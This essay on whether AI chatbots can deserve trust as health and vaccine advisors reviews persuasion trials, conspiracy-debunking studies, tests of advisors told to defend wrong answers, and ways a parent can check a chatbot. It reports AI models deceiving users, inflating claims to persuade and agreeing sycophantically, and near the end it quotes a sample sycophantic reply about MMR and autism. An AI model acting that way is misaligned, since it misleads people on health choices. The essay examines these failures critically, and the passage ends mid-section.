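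The speaker's identity can matter too. For *Does Diversity Matter for Health?* (2019), Marcella Alsan, Owen Garrick and Grant Graziani offered free check-ups to Black men in Oakland, California, and randomly assigned 637 of them to a Black or a non-Black male doctor. The doctor's race made little difference when the men chose services after seeing only his photograph. After meeting him, men with a Black doctor were about 18 percentage points more likely to accept the screening tests on offer and about 10 points more likely to get a flu vaccine. The shared background therefore seems to have had its effect through the conversation.

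Alsan and Sarah Eichmeyer later showed videos about flu vaccination to Black and white men without a college degree. Laypeople of the viewer's own race were more persuasive than medical experts, especially to the men least willing to have the vaccine. A chatbot has no background in common with its users, so it has to rely on what it says.

### A chatbot that got parents to book

The most successful chatbot trial took place in Chinese schools. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied parents whose daughters had not been vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), a common sexually transmitted virus that causes almost all cervical cancer. They randomly assigned 180 classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province and analysed results from 2,671 parents. Parents in half of the classes could use a GPT-4 chatbot for two weeks,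 and the rest received only the usual local promotion of the vaccine. The chatbot took its facts from a database of material from Chinese health authorities, and parents could ask either an "expert" persona, which gave references, or a warmer "nurse".

After two weeks, 7.1% of the parents with the chatbot had vaccinated their daughters or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the others. That is about one extra booking or vaccination for every 19 parents who had access to the chatbot. Nearly all of these were bookings. Only 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the other group had received a dose, partly because the version of the vaccine most parents preferred was scarce and often meant a wait of six months or more. The researchers checked doses against official records but relied on parents' reports for bookings.

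The chatbot did not make parents more willing to vaccinate. Willingness fell slightly in both groups, from 74% to 71% with the chatbot and from 72% to 68% without it. Confidence in the vaccine rose slightly, by about the same amount in both groups. But 49% of parents with the chatbot consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% of those without it. Parents with the chatbot also did a little better on a test of facts and rumours about HPV. The most likely explanation is that many parents already wanted the vaccine and the chatbot helped them act on that, often by sending them to a human expert.

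### Chatbots against official leaflets

Hou and colleagues' control group received nothing new. Sharath Guntuku, the senior author of a later trial, says in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026) that comparing a chatbot to nothing "isn't really a fair test."

That trial, reported in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026), recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain. Each had a child who was old enough for the HPV vaccine but, as far as the parent knew, hadn't had it. The researchers randomly assigned the parents to four groups. One saw no message, and one read web pages about the vaccine from their own country's health agency. The other two talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which wrote in its normal style for one group and kept to three sentences at a time for the other.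 Parents who read or chatted had to do so for at least three minutes.

Parents rated how likely they were to vaccinate the child within a year, from 0 to 100. Immediately afterwards, ratings were 13 points higher among parents who had read the official pages than among those who saw no message. The gain was 12 points for the normal chatbot and 8 for the brief one. By day 45, the gains had shrunk to 6 points for the official pages, 4 for the normal chatbot and 3 for the brief one, and only the first was statistically significant. No group reported significantly more vaccinations than the parents who saw no message.

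Guntuku concludes that the effect of the official pages lasted longer, but the 2-point gap between the pages and the normal chatbot at day 45 could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the chatbot did no better than existing web pages. Parents spent over a minute longer with the normal chatbot than with the pages and found it more empathetic, but they were no more persuaded.

A larger American trial had a similar result. *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* reports on 7,368 people who initially put their chance of vaccinating a child against HPV below 75 out of 100. Some didn't have children yet and answered about children they might have. Each participant talked to GPT-4 Turbo about the vaccine, read a CDC brochure, or talked to the same model about something else.

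Compared with the unrelated chat, the conversation about the vaccine raised intentions to vaccinate by 10 points for sons and 8 for daughters. The brochure raised them by 8 and 6, which was not significantly different from the conversation. Increases of more than 30 points were more common after the conversation, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. If the pattern is real, a conversation may persuade a few people much more than a brochure does, perhaps because a brochure doesn't address their particular worry.

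Sehgal and colleagues describe an earlier American trial in which a GPT-4 chatbot persuaded parents more than a CDC brochure did. But the parents spent much longer with the chatbot.

*Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports on a longer programme in Hong Kong with 177 adults hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. For five weeks, one group spent about an hour a week on an online lesson and a conversation with a chatbot that used motivational interviewing. The other group received links to government web pages on the same subjects. The chatbot's conversations followed a programmed structure, and one participant complained that it seemed stuck in "an infinite loop".

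The programme made no significant difference to vaccine hesitancy, its main target. At the end of the five weeks, the chatbot group scored 1.4 points higher out of 10 on readiness to have a vaccine and 12 points higher out of 100 on trust in the government's vaccine information. Neither difference was significant three months later. Even the short-term gains are uncertain, because both were only just significant and the researchers had removed many of the most extreme scores.

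The table compares the four vaccine trials. Gains are relative to the group without vaccine messages, except in Hong Kong, where the comparison group received government links.

| Trial | Contact with the AI | Compared with | Result at the end | Last follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues, 2,671 parents | Two weeks of access | Usual local promotion | Vaccinated or booked: 7.1% with the chatbot, 1.8% without | None after two weeks |
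| Sehgal and colleagues, 1,297 parents | At least 3 minutes | No message, or official web pages | Intent out of 100: normal chatbot +12, brief chatbot +8, web pages +13 | 45 days: +4, +3 and +6 |
| *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent*, 7,368 adults | One conversation | Unrelated chat, or a CDC brochure | Intent out of 100, for sons and daughters: chatbot +10 and +8, brochure +8 and +6 | None |
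| Li and colleagues, 177 adults | Five weekly sessions | Links to government pages | Hesitancy: no significant difference. Readiness out of 10: +1.4 | Six months: readiness +0.2 |

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the comparison groups. Sehgal and colleagues could have reported a clear success if they had compared their chatbot only with no message. Hou and colleagues' chatbot might have looked less impressive against a good leaflet. They also sent the chatbot group a link every four days as a reminder but sent the comparison group no reminders, so some parents may have booked because the messages kept the vaccine on their minds.

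The Chinese parents also met the chatbot through people and institutions they knew. Class teachers recruited them, and the chatbot's facts came from national health authorities. Leesa Lin, one of the researchers, told the German broadcaster DW that parents generally found the chatbot trustworthy, particularly when it "was introduced by credible health institutions." Such an introduction could make parents who distrust those institutions trust the chatbot less. The trial's results may therefore apply mostly to parents who already trusted them.

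Longer contact did not always have a larger effect. Three minutes with GPT-4o raised intentions by 12 points, while five weekly sessions in Hong Kong made no significant difference to hesitancy. But the Hong Kong programme had a harder task because it began after the worst of the pandemic, when several participants saw little need for another dose. By then, 78% had already had three, some only because the government or an employer required it. In the Chinese trial, parents who used the chatbot more than twice were about twice as likely to book or vaccinate as those who used it less, though parents who were already keen probably had more reason to come back.

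A parent who intends to vaccinate still has to find a clinic, get an appointment and perhaps pay. In the Chinese trial, an imported HPV vaccine cost $183 a dose. The chatbot could tell parents where to go and how to book, and this practical help may have mattered more than its arguments. Sehgal and colleagues gave American parents a link for scheduling a vaccination. None of those who had read the official pages clicked on it, even though those pages had raised stated intentions the most.

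However, that trial was too small and too short to show that higher intentions did not lead to more vaccinations. If the 6-point gain from the official pages was accurate and the extra vaccinations were spread evenly over the year, a group of 325 parents would have had only two or three more vaccinated children by day 45, too few for a trial of this size to detect reliably. The results for the normal chatbot are compatible with anything from slightly lower odds of vaccination to odds more than three times as high.

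### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Much of the interest in these chatbots began with an experiment on conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that corrections often fail because believers have different reasons for the same belief, and a general correction misses most of them. Their method had four steps:

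1. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them.
2. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in one sentence, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100.
3. The model, which had the participant's evidence and rating, argued against the theory over three rounds. A control group discussed a neutral subject with it, such as whether cats are better than dogs.
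4. Participants rated their belief again.

The conversations lasted about eight minutes on average. Across two experiments with 2,190 believers, confidence in the theory fell about 17 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and about 12 points more in the second. For theories about COVID-19, the difference was about 12 points. In the first experiment, 27% of those who heard the counterarguments ended up below the midpoint of the confidence scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect had hardly changed when the researchers contacted these participants again ten days and two months later.

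The HPV chatbots' gains seem to have been less durable. One possible reason is that GPT-4 Turbo answered evidence the participants had written out themselves, while Sehgal and colleagues' chatbot started with a reason the parent had rated highly on a standard list. Another is that someone who learns that a piece of evidence is false has less reason to return to the theory, but a parent's intention to make an appointment can fade even if their view of the vaccine hasn't changed.

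Later experiments have mostly supported the original result. Boissin and colleagues also found that belief fell, whoever people thought they were talking to. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 1,224 Americans who believed antisemitic conspiracy theories, and again found that belief fell substantially. These teams share several members with the original one, so they might also share its mistakes. That makes Ballot and colleagues' experiment with vaccine sceptics a useful comparison. It found a smaller fall when people knew they were talking to an AI.

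Researchers still disagree about what makes these conversations persuasive. In *Just the Facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand concluded that facts and evidence were essential, because the conversations stopped persuading people when they told the model to argue without either. But another team got people to doubt their beliefs without supplying any facts.

### Asking questions instead of supplying facts

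Street epistemology means talking to people about their beliefs by asking how they formed them and how reliable that method is. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* describes a test of this approach on people who believed a conspiracy theory but were not completely sure of it, rating it between 6 and 9 out of 10. Some talked to a chatbot that asked about their reasons and then their doubts. Others thought about their reasons, or about their doubts, without AI.

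Belief fell in all of these groups, with no significant difference between them. The chatbot may therefore have added little to what people could do alone with a written prompt. The study compared ratings before and after each task, and people who pick a high rating once sometimes pick a lower one the next time, even without an intervention. This probably accounts for only part of the fall, since belief in Costello and colleagues' control groups fell by just 1–3%.

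Asking questions may suit a chatbot whose user distrusts its sources, because the user doesn't have to accept any facts from it and the chatbot can't invent any. But when the researchers asked another group to consider their doubts about ordinary claims, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, belief in those claims fell by about as much. Reflection seems to weaken whatever belief a person reflects on. A parent who rightly thinks that the measles vaccine works might become less sure after ten minutes of sincere questions about how they know.

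The questions also had no detectable effect on the most conspiracy-minded people, and may even have strengthened some of their beliefs. Costello and colleagues found that factual arguments still lowered confidence by about 9 points in a similar group, the tenth of their participants who believed the most conspiracy theories. The two studies used different samples and methods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that strong believers need evidence as well as questions.

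### Did the trials reach people who distrust experts?

None of the four vaccine trials selected people for distrusting experts. The American HPV trial selected people by their intentions to vaccinate, which can be low even in parents who distrust nobody. Parents in Sehgal and colleagues' trial rated the importance of different reasons for not vaccinating on a scale up to 100. Side effects averaged 70, their child not being sexually active averaged 65, and not believing in vaccinations averaged 32. Many of these parents could have trusted their doctor completely and still thought the vaccine could wait.

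The Chinese trial is even less relevant to distrustful parents. About 73% of the parents in it were willing to vaccinate before it began, and its main outcomes did not include trust.

Sehgal and colleagues asked parents how much they trusted public health agencies, and the average answer was 3.1 out of 5. They then checked whether the effects of the messages varied with 13 characteristics, including politics, religion and trust in AI, and found no significant differences. Trust in public health agencies was not one of the 13. The overall average could have hidden an advantage for the chatbot over the official pages among parents who distrust the agencies that wrote them. The researchers have published their data, so others could test for this, but with about 325 parents in each group, they could detect only a large difference.

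The Hong Kong trial comes closer, because its participants rated their trust in the government's vaccine information at only 40 out of 100. It is also the only one of the four to measure whether that trust changed. One participant who had felt the vaccines were developed too fast found the data on safety and side effects reassuring. But Li and colleagues did not report separate results for the least trusting people, and one of the five lessons was about the government's own efforts against COVID-19. They asked about trust in the government, so the results don't show whether people trusted the chatbot.

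The most direct evidence comes from the conspiracy experiments. Costello and colleagues measured trust in institutions in their second experiment and found that the conversations changed people's minds less when that trust was low. The same was true of low trust in AI. The people an AI advisor would most need to reach were therefore among the hardest to persuade, though the conversations still had an effect on them. When the researchers estimated the effect for people with different combinations of characteristics, the smallest was a fall in confidence of nearly 7 points. People with very little trust in AI lowered their confidence by about 10 points.

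These figures come from people who had agreed to join a paid online study and talk to a chatbot. Costello and colleagues think it unlikely that many committed believers would choose to talk to one. Some people also leave after signing up. In Sehgal and colleagues' trial, 72 parents in the two chatbot groups started the session but didn't give a final rating, compared with 20 in the other two groups. Parents who gave no final rating were slightly more hesitant about vaccines to begin with. A better trial would recruit people with little trust in health agencies, offer them either a chatbot or an official page, and count those who refuse or give up as well as those who finish.

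### Why a changed mind is not enough

Even if a chatbot did persuade distrustful parents, their trust might not be warranted. The reliability of the advice is the easier part to establish, and the chatbots did well on it. A clinician checked 50 of the fact-heavy replies in Sehgal and colleagues' trial and found them all accurate. In the American HPV trial, another AI model checked 15,559 claims and judged 0.4% medically inaccurate. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from Costello and colleagues' conversations as true and the other as misleading.

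Warranted trust also has to respond to reliability, and a rise in intentions to vaccinate doesn't show that it does. Sehgal and colleagues instructed their chatbot to "very effectively persuade parents" to vaccinate. It had to recommend the vaccine whatever it might have concluded from the evidence, so the recommendation itself was almost no evidence that parents should vaccinate. The advice could be valuable only because of the facts the chatbot gave and the parents' ability to judge them. But before the conversation, the parents read an on-screen reminder that "AI is neutral and nonjudgmental". Any parent who was persuaded because the chatbot seemed neutral was misled about it, even if all its facts were correct.

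A dishonest advisor could produce the same rise in belief. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that AI can argue people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them (*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, 2026). Trials that use only accurate chatbots can't show whether participants would have noticed a dishonest one.

In the 2024 experiments, about 1.2% of the participants (only about 25 people) named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK-Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of experiments on mind control. GPT-4 Turbo had instructions to argue against these beliefs too, but participants' confidence in them did not fall significantly. People may have resisted bad arguments, which would be encouraging. Or the model may have admitted that the conspiracy was real, in which case the result reflects the model's behaviour rather than its users'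 judgement.

A trial that measures only people's intentions to vaccinate can score a frank advisor below a less frank one, because hearing openly about a vaccine's drawbacks can make people less willing to have it but more trusting of the source. Such a trial would also record a failure when a parent listens carefully, believes every figure and still decides to wait, although that parent may have used the advice well. One participant in Hong Kong said the chatbot had prompted her to search online for more information before deciding. That is a better sign of warranted trust than a higher readiness score, because someone who checks an advisor's claims has a chance of finding out when it is wrong.

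Jacovi and colleagues' experiment, in which the advisor secretly gets worse, would test for warranted trust more directly. But an ethics committee would have good reason to reject a trial that misinformed parents about a real vaccine. Researchers could use an invented vaccine for an invented disease, but the parents would have nothing at stake.

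## How can a user tell whether an AI advisor deserves trust?

Parents in the vaccine trials mostly talked to accurate chatbots. Psychologists have also tested how people respond to advisors with instructions to be wrong.

### Following an advisor that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. One question was whether a real billiard ball or a model of the Earth at the same size would be smoother. People typically got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually an OpenAI model, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

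The researchers told the model which answer to defend. In the first four conversations it defended the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant. Some groups learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback. The table shows how many people switched to the AI's answer in the fifth conversation.

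| Experiment | Average confidence in own answer beforehand | Feedback? | AI always right so far | AI right half the time | AI always wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 95% | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | 90% | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

In the third experiment, with 420 students, the AI argued for the wrong answer to the question each student had been most confidently right about. Among students who got feedback, 67% of those with a previously reliable advisor gave up their correct answer, compared with 21% of those whose advisor had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48% respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

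Jacovi and colleagues consider trust warranted when it follows changes in a model's accuracy. People's trust did not meet this standard without feedback, and only partly met it with feedback. In the first experiment, people rated the advisor that had always been wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% of them adopted its next answer. A good record also has a drawback, because it helped the AI in the third experiment talk two-thirds of people out of something true.

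People without feedback did notice some of the errors. In the second experiment, they said the advisor that was always wrong made more mistakes than the one that was always right, but they followed both equally often. People who rated themselves more expert in the subject were no better at resisting the AI, though people who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly better.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors and found that people trusted the AI before seeing evidence that it was reliable. When an advisor disagreed with someone in the first conversation, 83% of people switched to the AI's answer, while 50% switched to the human's.

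Most participants in the first three experiments were psychology students, who faced no consequences for being wrong about a billiard ball. A parent deciding about a vaccine might be more careful, but is also less likely to find out afterwards who was right.

### Why vaccines give so little feedback

Suppose a chatbot says that a vaccine causes a serious reaction in 1 child in 100,000, and the true figure is 1 in 10,000. A family that vaccinates two children has a 99.98% chance of seeing no reaction, compared with 99.998% if the chatbot were right. Those chances are nearly the same, so the family can't detect even a tenfold error from its own experience.

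The benefits are just as hard to see, because a family can't observe an illness that a vaccine prevented. The HPV vaccine prevents cancers that would have appeared only decades later.

Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments learned the correct answer within minutes, from a source they had no reason to doubt. Parents get feedback like that on some questions, such as whether a clinic is open on Saturday or whether a sore arm will clear up in a few days, but not on the questions that make them hesitate.

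### A convincing answer may be wrong

Without feedback, a parent may judge the advisor by how convincing it is. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured what makes an AI convincing and what happens to its accuracy. Nearly 77,000 British adults each talked to one of 19 models that tried to persuade them about a political issue. The researchers then used AI to assess the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims and checked its assessments against those of professional fact-checkers.

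Researchers tested eight persuasion strategies and found that the most effective was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 when they told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. But models that made more claims also tended to make less accurate ones. With the fact-heavy strategy, 62% of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and strategy, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. Across all combinations, an average of 16% of claims were inaccurate.

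The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The false claims more likely appear because a model producing a lot of facts runs out of good ones.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by 7 pence.

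The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it could write. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The AI's effect on opinions also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later.

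Listeners could barely tell which claims were false. The correlation between a persuader's share of inaccurate claims and the listener's feeling that the persuader had lied was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship. People also felt they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims, about as much as from accurate ones.

Across their experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that when someone was 50% confident, an AI would win them over 83% of the time if it argued for the truth and 82% of the time if it argued for a falsehood. The likelihood ratio is 1.01, so for that person, being convinced is almost no evidence that the AI is right. For someone who was 90% confident, the figures were 77% and 60%, a ratio of about 1.3. These estimates come from quiz questions, but a parent who asks a chatbot about a vaccine is often unsure too.

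### Goldman's five tests on a chatbot

A parent can still try the five tests that Goldman proposed for choosing between human experts.

A layperson can check a chatbot's arithmetic, or ask for the strongest objection to a claim and see whether the chatbot answers it. Judging its medical reasoning is much harder. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, cites a study of an older ChatGPT model in which expert and non-expert raters agreed on only 34% of its answers to people describing symptoms. Goldman warned that skilled debaters can seem better informed than they are, which is a bigger problem now that AI can beat the world's best debaters.

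A parent can also check for agreement by asking a second chatbot, which takes a minute. But they can't easily find out whether the two chatbots are independent, and models from different companies often share errors.

Published test scores are evidence of a chatbot's medical competence, much as a degree is for a doctor. A user can look up the scores but can't check them, so relying on them means trusting that the testers were competent and honest.

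A parent can find out some of a developer's interests, such as how it makes money and whether it sponsors events for health officials. But the developer's instructions to the model and choice of training text are mostly hidden. A parent also can't tell from a chatbot's mistakes whether they are honest errors or deliberate deception. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, people whose advisor had always been wrong rated the two explanations as almost equally likely (5.7 for honest error and 5.9 for deception, out of 7), although the researchers had told that advisor to mislead them.

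The last test is the track record, which Goldman thought might be the best evidence of expertise. A parent can apply this test alone, but only to questions whose answers the parent can check.

### What ten correct answers show

Suppose a parent thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be 95% accurate or 70% accurate. The parent asks it ten questions, looks up the answers and finds all ten correct.

- A 95% accurate advisor gets ten out of ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.
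- A 70% accurate advisor does so with probability 0.70¹⁰, or about 2.8%.

The likelihood ratio is about 21 to 1, so the parent should now be about 95% sure that the chatbot is the better of the two. If it had got one of the ten wrong, the ratio would have been only 2.6 to 1.

An evening of checking can expose a poor advisor, but it can't distinguish a good one from a very good one. Ten correct answers in a row favour a 95% accurate advisor over a 90% accurate one by only 1.7 to 1. Reaching 21 to 1 would take 57 correct answers in a row.

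The calculation also assumes that the chatbot is as accurate on vaccine safety as on the questions the parent checked. Two chatbots could both get 95% of checkable questions right, while one gets 95% of vaccine safety questions right and the other only 70%. Both are equally likely to give ten correct answers about fevers and bus timetables, so those answers don't help the parent work out which chatbot they are using.

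There are good reasons to expect such a gap. Questions a parent can check tend to have settled answers that appear in thousands of places in the training text. When users can spot a mistake, developers hear about it and can correct it. Political or commercial pressure is also more likely to affect what a chatbot says about vaccines than about the boiling point of water.

A chatbot's accuracy can also vary within a single subject, such as vaccines. In *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge*, Chen, Wass and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 1,886 multiple-choice questions about 14 vaccines. The models got 93% right on common misconceptions but 82.5% on doses and recommendations. A parent who tested a chatbot on well-known myths might then rely on it for a vaccination schedule, where the models' error rate was two and a half times as high.

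The parent can improve the test by asking about vaccines that turned out to be harmful, because a parent most needs to know how often the advisor would call an unsafe vaccine safe. For example, the maker of RotaShield, an early vaccine against rotavirus, withdrew it in 1999 after studies linked it to a rare bowel obstruction. A chatbot that calls RotaShield perfectly safe has failed badly. One that explains the problem has shown that it will report a harm that health agencies announced long ago, but not that it would recognise one they had missed or hidden.

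### How accurate are chatbots on vaccines and health?

Professional testers can check far more answers than a parent can. The 13 models Chen and colleagues tested averaged 86% on questions in English, 84% in Spanish and 80% in Chinese. The best scored about 90% overall. As a group, the models did better on flu (90.5%) than on dengue (76.4%), perhaps because people write more about flu.

The researchers also examined 150 of the wrong answers. In about half, the model gave a general statement when the question called for a rule about a particular vaccine. In other cases it got a specific rule wrong. One model recommended two doses for people aged 15 or over who needed three, and another failed to say that pregnant women should not have a certain live vaccine. A parent would have trouble noticing either mistake.

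*Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models* found a higher average accuracy, 93%, for ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and DeepSeek on vaccine questions in Polish. Chatbots did worse on open questions in the *BMJ Open* audit, where about half of their health answers had problems. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026), which appears to describe the same audit, reports that a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic". These figures aren't directly comparable, because a multiple-choice question has one right answer, while an auditor can also mark down an answer for omissions.

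Chen and colleagues tested only models from the first half of 2025 or earlier. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.6 times as high for the newer models in the study as for the older ones, so current models probably score higher.

Better models may not help as much when people use them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a randomised study of 1,298 British adults. Each read about a patient's symptoms, named conditions that might explain them, and decided what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever sources they liked. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using those models did so in fewer than 35%, which was no better than the control group.

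The models could answer correctly, but people left out details or didn't pick the right suggestion from several. A parent asking whether a vaccine is safe for a particular child could likewise leave out an allergy or an immune disorder. A published score of 90% measures the model's answers to complete questions, so the conclusion the parent draws may be less accurate.

### Checks a parent can make

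A parent can catch invented studies and misquoted figures by looking up the studies a chatbot cites and checking the figures against them. If a fifth of the chatbot's claims are false, checking three at random has about a 49% chance of catching at least one false claim, and checking ten has about an 89% chance. Checking citations doesn't reveal whether the chatbot left out studies that point the other way, or whether the studies it cited were any good.

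Asking the same question from opposite stances can expose sycophancy. In one conversation the parent writes, "I think this vaccine caused my child's rash. Am I right?" In a new one, the parent says the vaccine had nothing to do with it and again asks, "Am I right?" The sycophantic advisor described earlier agreed with 95% of users who were right and 90% of those who were wrong, while the discerning one agreed with 95% and 20%. If the two replies are independent, the discerning advisor gives the same verdict on the vaccine both times in 77% of cases, and the sycophantic one in only 14%. A consistent verdict is therefore 5.5 times as likely from the discerning advisor.

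This may be the most useful check for the effort, because it takes five minutes and requires no medical knowledge or trust in anyone. But a chatbot with a fixed bias would pass by giving the same wrong answer twice. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations might also recognise the parent, who should therefore turn its memory off.

A user can also test an AI by arguing back, but the result is harder to interpret. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the AI backed down in 8% of conversations in which it was defending a falsehood, and only once in 1,467 when it was defending the truth. Backing down strongly suggested that the AI had been wrong in those experiments, but the models had been instructed to hold their position. Naveed and Fain found that ordinary chatbots often abandon correct answers under pressure, so backing down may only show that a chatbot yields to pressure. Standing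 firm is also weak evidence that an AI is right, since GPT-5 never backed down in 702 conversations, including many in which it was defending a falsehood.

Comparing models from different developers can reveal one model's quirks or one company's bias. In Chen and colleagues' test, Gemini 1.5 Pro got 88% of the English questions right but only 45.5% of the Chinese ones. Checking its answers against almost any other model would often have exposed this weakness. *Multidomain Expert Evaluation of Leading Large Language Models* (Di Pumpo, Villani and colleagues, 2026) also found that leading models gave vaccine information of uneven quality. When two chatbots disagree, the parent knows that at least one is wrong and can look further, but two that agree may be repeating the same mistake.

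Independent evaluations measure how often a model is wrong across hundreds of difficult questions, which none of these checks can do. But these evaluations can go out of date within months, and a developer may train a model on the published questions, which would raise its score without making it a better advisor. A parent should check that the evaluation covers the model they are using and asks questions similar to their own.

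### What warnings do

Many chatbots display a warning such as "AI can make mistakes". In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether fuller warnings work better. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to see that line alone or a series of cards about specific risks, with examples of bad answers. Some of the cards focused on health, and some also explained how the technology produces such errors. Everyone then viewed the same five health conversations.

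The cards reduced trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5, and health-specific cards reduced it more than general ones. Explaining how the errors arise had no clear extra effect. But the cards didn't significantly change how confident people were about when to rely on AI, which averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them. Many participants wrote that they should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how.

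Among people who saw only the standard line, those who knew least about AI trusted it most. The cards brought their trust closer to that of better-informed people, which is probably an improvement. People who already understood AI became more confident about when to use it, while people who didn't enjoy analytical thinking became less confident.

The experiment didn't measure whether people then relied on good answers and rejected bad ones, and lower trust alone wouldn't make them do so. A warning under every answer doesn't help a parent tell right answers from wrong ones. If it makes the parent discount everything equally, they may reject sound advice about measles along with an invented statistic. A warning attached to a particular weak point, such as "check this dosing interval with a pharmacist", would show the parent what to check.

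### Who checks the evaluators?

Chen and colleagues checked their answer key against guidance from health authorities and published research. A parent who distrusts those sources could take the 93% score on misconceptions to mean only that chatbots repeat the official line 93% of the time. The same parent might dismiss Zhou and colleagues' study because the CDC helped fund it. Asking a second organisation to certify the first doesn't solve this, because the parent can distrust the second one too.

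The chain of evaluators can end with something the parent can check, such as whether a quotation is accurate or whether a chatbot gives the same verdict when the question is asked from either side. It can also end with a person the parent already trusts. Most adults in the KFF poll had a doctor or other provider they trusted, who could review a chatbot's answer. Those without one would need an evaluator they have some reason to believe.

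An evaluator's interests can help a user decide how much weight to give its approval. Suppose an honest evaluator would approve 90% of accurate chatbots and 20% of inaccurate ones, so its approval has a likelihood ratio of 4.5. A parent who thinks there is an even chance that the evaluator would approve anything the health agencies like should cut the ratio to about 1.6. The approval would then raise the parent's estimate that the chatbot is accurate from 50% to only about 61%.

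Now suppose the evaluator is a group of vaccine critics, and there is a 50% chance that it would condemn every chatbot that defends vaccines. If the group approves the chatbot, the ratio stays at 4.5 and the estimate should rise to 82%, because a group determined to condemn it would never have approved it. Its condemnation would be much weaker evidence.

Critics and health researchers could also run an evaluation together. Each side would write half the questions, and they would agree on the scoring before seeing any answers. They might never agree on whether a vaccine is safe, but they could agree on what a particular study measured, how many children took part and what it found. They could then score the chatbot on whether it reports the studies accurately and includes the ones each side considers most important.

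A good score would show the parent that the chatbot doesn't distort the evidence, but not that the evidence is sound. It would mean little to someone who believes the researchers invented their data.

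## How should an AI advisor answer someone who distrusts the experts?

Suppose a parent tells a chatbot that nobody can trust the CDC, then asks whether the MMR vaccine causes autism. The chatbot could side with the parent, repeat an agency's statement, or give reasons that are sound even if the parent is right about the CDC.

### Three answers to the same question

A chatbot that yields to the parent might reply:

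An AI advisor should not try to win a distrustful parent's confidence with an answer like this: "You're right to be sceptical. The CDC has misled people before, and many parents have noticed changes in their children soon after the MMR vaccine. Experts still disagree about autism, so it makes sense to wait until you feel comfortable." Large studies have found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and delaying the vaccine leaves a child unprotected against measles for longer.

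The parent would probably like this answer, but it is misleading. Parents do notice changes soon after the vaccine, because signs of autism often appear at about that age anyway. "Experts still disagree" wrongly suggests that the evidence is evenly balanced.

A chatbot that recites an agency might reply:

> According to the CDC, reviews have found strong evidence that the MMR vaccine is not associated with autism. The CDC also says that studies have not ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism. I suggest talking to your healthcare provider.

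This is a fair summary of *Autism and Vaccines*, the web page that the CDC rewrote in November 2025. Funk (2026) reports in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* that the agency revised the page again in July 2026 but still described "vaccines do not cause autism" as a claim without an evidence base. A parent who distrusts the CDC has little reason to believe any of this, and one who trusts it may be confused. The two statements conflict less than they seem, because the second is mainly about vaccines that babies get before their first birthday, and the MMR vaccine usually comes later.

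A chatbot that gives reasons might reply:

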